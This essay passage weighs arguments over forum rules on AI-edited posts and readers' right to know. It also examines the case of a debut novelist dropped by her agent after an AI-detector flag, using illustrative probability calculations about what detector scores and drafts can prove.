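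The exchange settled Nanda's case but made the rule harder to state. Another user, who dictates drafts and has Claude clean up the transcript, said the clean-up was mostly removing stutters. Nanda's dictation includes changes of mind and additions to earlier sections, which the model sorts out. Both users call this cleaning up, but Nanda's method leaves more decisions to the model.

One use the EA Forum recommends for co-written posts is turning a spoken "mind-dump" into bullet points, then into an essay, then into bullets again with a model's help. The example ends, "It turns out good." In the discouraged example, an author has a model write a post from bullet points and publishes it unedited, and the post is bad. The forum separates the two by quality and effort, whereas LessWrong would require a block for both.

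### The argument that only content matters

Critics of these rules argue that a text should be judged by its content and not by its origin. The comment *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* makes the case in several points, the first of which comes down to this:

1. The value of a comment lies in what it says.
2. AI editing does not make what a comment says less valuable.
3. A forum should restrict comments only for lacking value.
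4. So a forum should not restrict AI editing as such.

The commenter calls it a genetic fallacy to dismiss an idea because of where it came from. That is right about arguments, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it and a reader can check the proof line by line.

But much online writing asks readers to take someone's word for something. The heat-pump owner says her November bill fell to 130 euros. Nobody else can check that, so readers believe it only because a person who paid the bill says so. LessWrong's exemption for code is consistent with this, since readers can run code without trusting its author.

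Supporters of AI editing can answer that the owner is still the witness after a model has fixed her commas. That defends the corrected post but not the rewritten one, in which the model added a claim about what "many installers" do. The second premise therefore depends on the size of the edit and whether the author checks it. The British study of political paragraphs found that many authors hardly check.

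A forum would struggle to punish careless checking while leaving AI tools alone, because moderators can't observe the checking. They see only the finished text and perhaps a statement by the author, and LessWrong's moderators say that many new users who vouch for their posts are submitting slop.

The third premise leaves out the time it takes to find out whether a text is any good. The EA Forum's moderators describe posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, surrounded by repetition. Readers can vote such a post down only after spending time on it. Several people in the Hacker News debate added that a long comment used to be a sign that its writer thought it worth the effort.

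A forum may also want more than valuable content. In 2025, dang wrote that Hacker News would be better off with a non-native speaker's original wording than an AI-corrected version, because the site wants to hear people in their own voice.

The comment also argues that AI help belongs on a scale with spell-checkers, thesauruses and friends who proofread, so any line is arbitrary. The two ends of that scale still differ, but the objection does count against a rule that bans a comma added by a model and permits a rewrite by a friend. The comment calls the ban unenforceable as well, and the detector tests support this for light edits. But dang regards the written rules mainly as a basis for explaining how the site should be used. Even so, a rule that moderators can't check may deter only honest users.

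A ban's effect on non-native speakers is the hardest to dismiss. In the British study, AI help made readers much more likely to think a writer was a native speaker, so a ban takes away a real benefit. The commenter kelnos wants comments to come entirely from a human brain, but would still make an exception for people who use a model to fix errors that get in the way of understanding.

On LessWrong, *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* raised the issue before the policy changed. Its author describes drafting the text first and then using a model to check grammar and phrasing. The new exemption for light edits covers the grammar checks, but it covers the phrasing checks only if the model leaves most sentences unchanged. Other communities have tightened their rules. In October 2026, the moderators of Reddit's open-source forum barred AI projects and added rules that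 also shut out people who don't speak English, as Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*.

### The argument that readers are entitled to know

The other side holds that readers have a right to know whose words they are reading. A commenter on the EA Forum argued this at length, and the reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. When people post under their own name, readers take the words to be theirs.
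2. Readers rely on this, for example when they judge the author or enjoy the exchange.
3. AI editing can make it false.
4. Readers can't find out by reading.
5. So authors or sites owe readers a notice.

The first premise depends on convention. Few people assume that a minister wrote every word of a speech, and newspaper readers know that editors change articles. Readers are more likely to assume that forum commenters wrote their own words, because people on forums are talking to one another. The EA Forum commenter compared AI writing to using half of a research assistant's words without saying so.

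Another commenter objected that the second premise puts too much weight on wording. Under a rule about wording, someone could accept a model's false findings and write them up in their own words without having to tell readers, while someone who checked every claim but reworked the text many times with a model would have to label it. If readers care about reliable claims, such a rule flags the wrong person. The first commenter accepted the example but replied that research quality was a separate matter, which votes could sort out. This commenter cared about direct contact with another mind.

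That reply clarifies the disagreement but also narrows the argument. A wish for human contact explains why some readers want a notice, but it does not by itself create a duty for authors writing for readers with other interests. The case for a duty is stronger when readers would be misled about something they act on, such as the author's experience or how confident the author is.

On the third premise, Nanda suggested that authors could state that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A LessWrong moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but did not trust people to apply it, saying that even experienced users often misjudged their own texts. Authors who are sure of a heavily edited post can ask the moderators to check it before publication and exempt it from the block. This is a sensible safeguard, although it takes time for both authors and moderators.

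Readers can't tell when a model has made only light edits, such as fixing the spelling, but those who often write with AI are better at noticing heavy edits. A right to know about AI editing would be weakest for light edits, because there is little for readers to know. One reader on the EA Forum complained about having to skip notices at the top of posts that said AI had helped with copy-editing. This reader wanted a notice at the start only if a model had written large sections directly.

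Even if all the premises hold, they support a notice, not a ban. The notice has to describe the help accurately, since readers react more harshly to AI authorship than to AI help in most kinds of writing. Nanda said he would expect text in a LessWrong block to be slop, although Habryka had tried to design the blocks to be unobtrusive. A label with that reputation would mislead readers about a carefully edited text. Nanda proposed a scale of AI involvement instead, but Habryka objected that readers of a post marked "50% AI written" would not know which of its reported experiences were real.

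### When a score counts as proof

In November 2026, the literary agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after a British publisher's scan with Pangram indicated AI-generated text. O'Keefe explained her decision in a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reprinted on Substack. Mertens denies using AI to write the book.

The agency, Andrew Nurnberg Associates, forbids clients by contract from using AI in their work beyond background research. O'Keefe wrote that Mertens had said categorically, before signing, that she had used none. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through two other detectors, Grammarly's and Winston AI's, which both classed them as human. After the publisher called, Mertens showed O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans. Mertens said she had used Grammarly's tools for punctuation,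 grammar and formatting, but had not used a language model to construct her prose.

O'Keefe concluded that the scan contradicted this account. She stopped representing Mertens "out of an abundance of caution", suspended all deals and promised to unwind those already agreed. *An AI Detector Cost a Debut Novelist Her Agent* (Foster, 2026) cites a trade newsletter's report that the deals included a two-book deal in Germany and offers in the Netherlands and Italy.

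Mertens has since issued a statement. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), she says that drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel herself. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) adds that she is taking legal advice. (Entangled Text sells AI writing software for novelists.)

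O'Keefe's position is understandable, because she was offering the book to several publishers on the assurance that it was human work, and she wrote that she could not represent anything "AI generated or enhanced". But she did not say in her letter which passages Pangram flagged or how much of the novel they made up, and one suspicious page would call for a different response than a whole suspicious book.

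The length of a novel makes this detail important. Suppose a detector checks a 100,000-word manuscript in 200 passages and wrongly flags one unaided passage in 1,000. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

These figures are invented. In practice, false flags probably cluster among writers whose style resembles a model's, so most authors would face a lower risk and a few would see many passages flagged.

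The scan also didn't establish what the author did, which is what the contract concerns. Read strictly, a ban on AI beyond background research might even cover a grammar tool. The score alone doesn't show whether a model wrote or rewrote some passages, correction software left traces, or the detector misjudged unaided prose.

The two clean results don't cancel the flag either, because O'Keefe had tested only portions of the book, and those detectors may not have been given the passages that Pangram flagged. Foster warns against counting the verdicts as two to one, but her evidence that a single detector can be inconsistent is weaker. She cites a test in which Winston AI scored one passage of a disputed French novel at 53% and another at 0%. Both scores could be right, since AI may have been used on one passage and not the other.

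An agent doesn't need proof to drop a client. Suppose that continuing with a book that turns out to break the rule would cost the agent *a*, and that dropping an honest author would cost *c*. If *p* is the probability that the author broke the rule, dropping her is cheaper on average when

*p* > *c* / (*a* + *c*)

With made-up values of 10 for *a* and 2 for *c*, the agent would drop the client at any probability above 17%. If *c* also included the honest author's loss of 12, it would be 14 and the threshold would rise to 58%. So a decision that is prudent for the agent can be very unfair to the author, even when the agent has weighed the evidence correctly.

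Foster says she doesn't know whether Mertens used AI, but considers the evidence that ended Mertens's representation weaker than Mertens's defence. Friedman, who advises writers on publishing, reports that some agents were angry that O'Keefe had not defended her client. Friedman thinks that detection software has become very useful for judging whole manuscripts, and that many of its critics rely on old results or short samples.

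### What drafts and logs can prove

Writers often save drafts to answer accusations of using AI. Friedman (2026) argues in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* that this rarely helps. A writer can give a chatbot notes and an unfinished manuscript and ask it to repair the plot, improve the ending or fix the pacing. Good notes and drafts make the chatbot more effective, so an author who used AI heavily may have as many of them as one who used none.

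How much the drafts should count depends on how much likelier an honest author is to have them. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence with AI use / probability without)

If one manuscript in ten breaks the rule, and those manuscripts are 100 times as likely to be flagged as the rest, a flag raises the odds that a manuscript broke the rule from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of 92%. If 90% of honest authors and 60% of rule-breakers could produce eleven drafts and a notebook, producing them lowers the probability to 88%. If only 10% of rule-breakers could, it falls to 55%. Friedman and Foster disagree largely about what percentage of rule-breakers could produce such evidence, and nobody has measured it.

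The strength of the flag matters just as much. If the flag were only ten times as likely for books that break the rule as for books that follow it, the probability that the book broke the rule would be 53% before considering the drafts and 43% after, even with the less helpful figure of 60%. These numbers are illustrative and are not evidence about Mertens.

Some records are better evidence of who wrote a text than others. Finished drafts show that a text developed, but not who made the changes. A version history with times can show whether a chapter grew over weeks or appeared in one paste. A log of every keystroke is more detailed, but a person can retype a model's version from another window. One Hacker News user says he types all his comments himself, including those he has checked with a model, so a log would show only his typing. Handwritten notes support a claim to the ideas but show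 little about the final wording.

Even with a perfect log, someone still has to interpret the rule, as Dycke and colleagues found when they traced the origin of each word. A log could prove that a model changed 40 words in a chapter, but whether that breaks a ban on AI "in the creation" of a book depends on the contract.

Evidence of AI use in drafts can also count against an author. Les Éditions du Boréal, a Canadian publisher, cut ties with Thélyson Orélien over alleged AI use in a novel longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, the French literary prize. Friedman writes that the publisher had found evidence of AI use in early versions. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata, the hidden information stored with a file. The publisher said it could not establish exactly how AI had been used.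 Such markers can show that some text passed through a chatbot, but not whether the author asked it for a full chapter or a list of typos.

Friedman therefore advises writers not to make a special effort to create a paper trail. That goes too far for disputes over a single pasted chapter, because a timed version history could settle the matter. The advice is sounder for disputes over editing, since a writer can type in a model's suggestions one sentence at a time.
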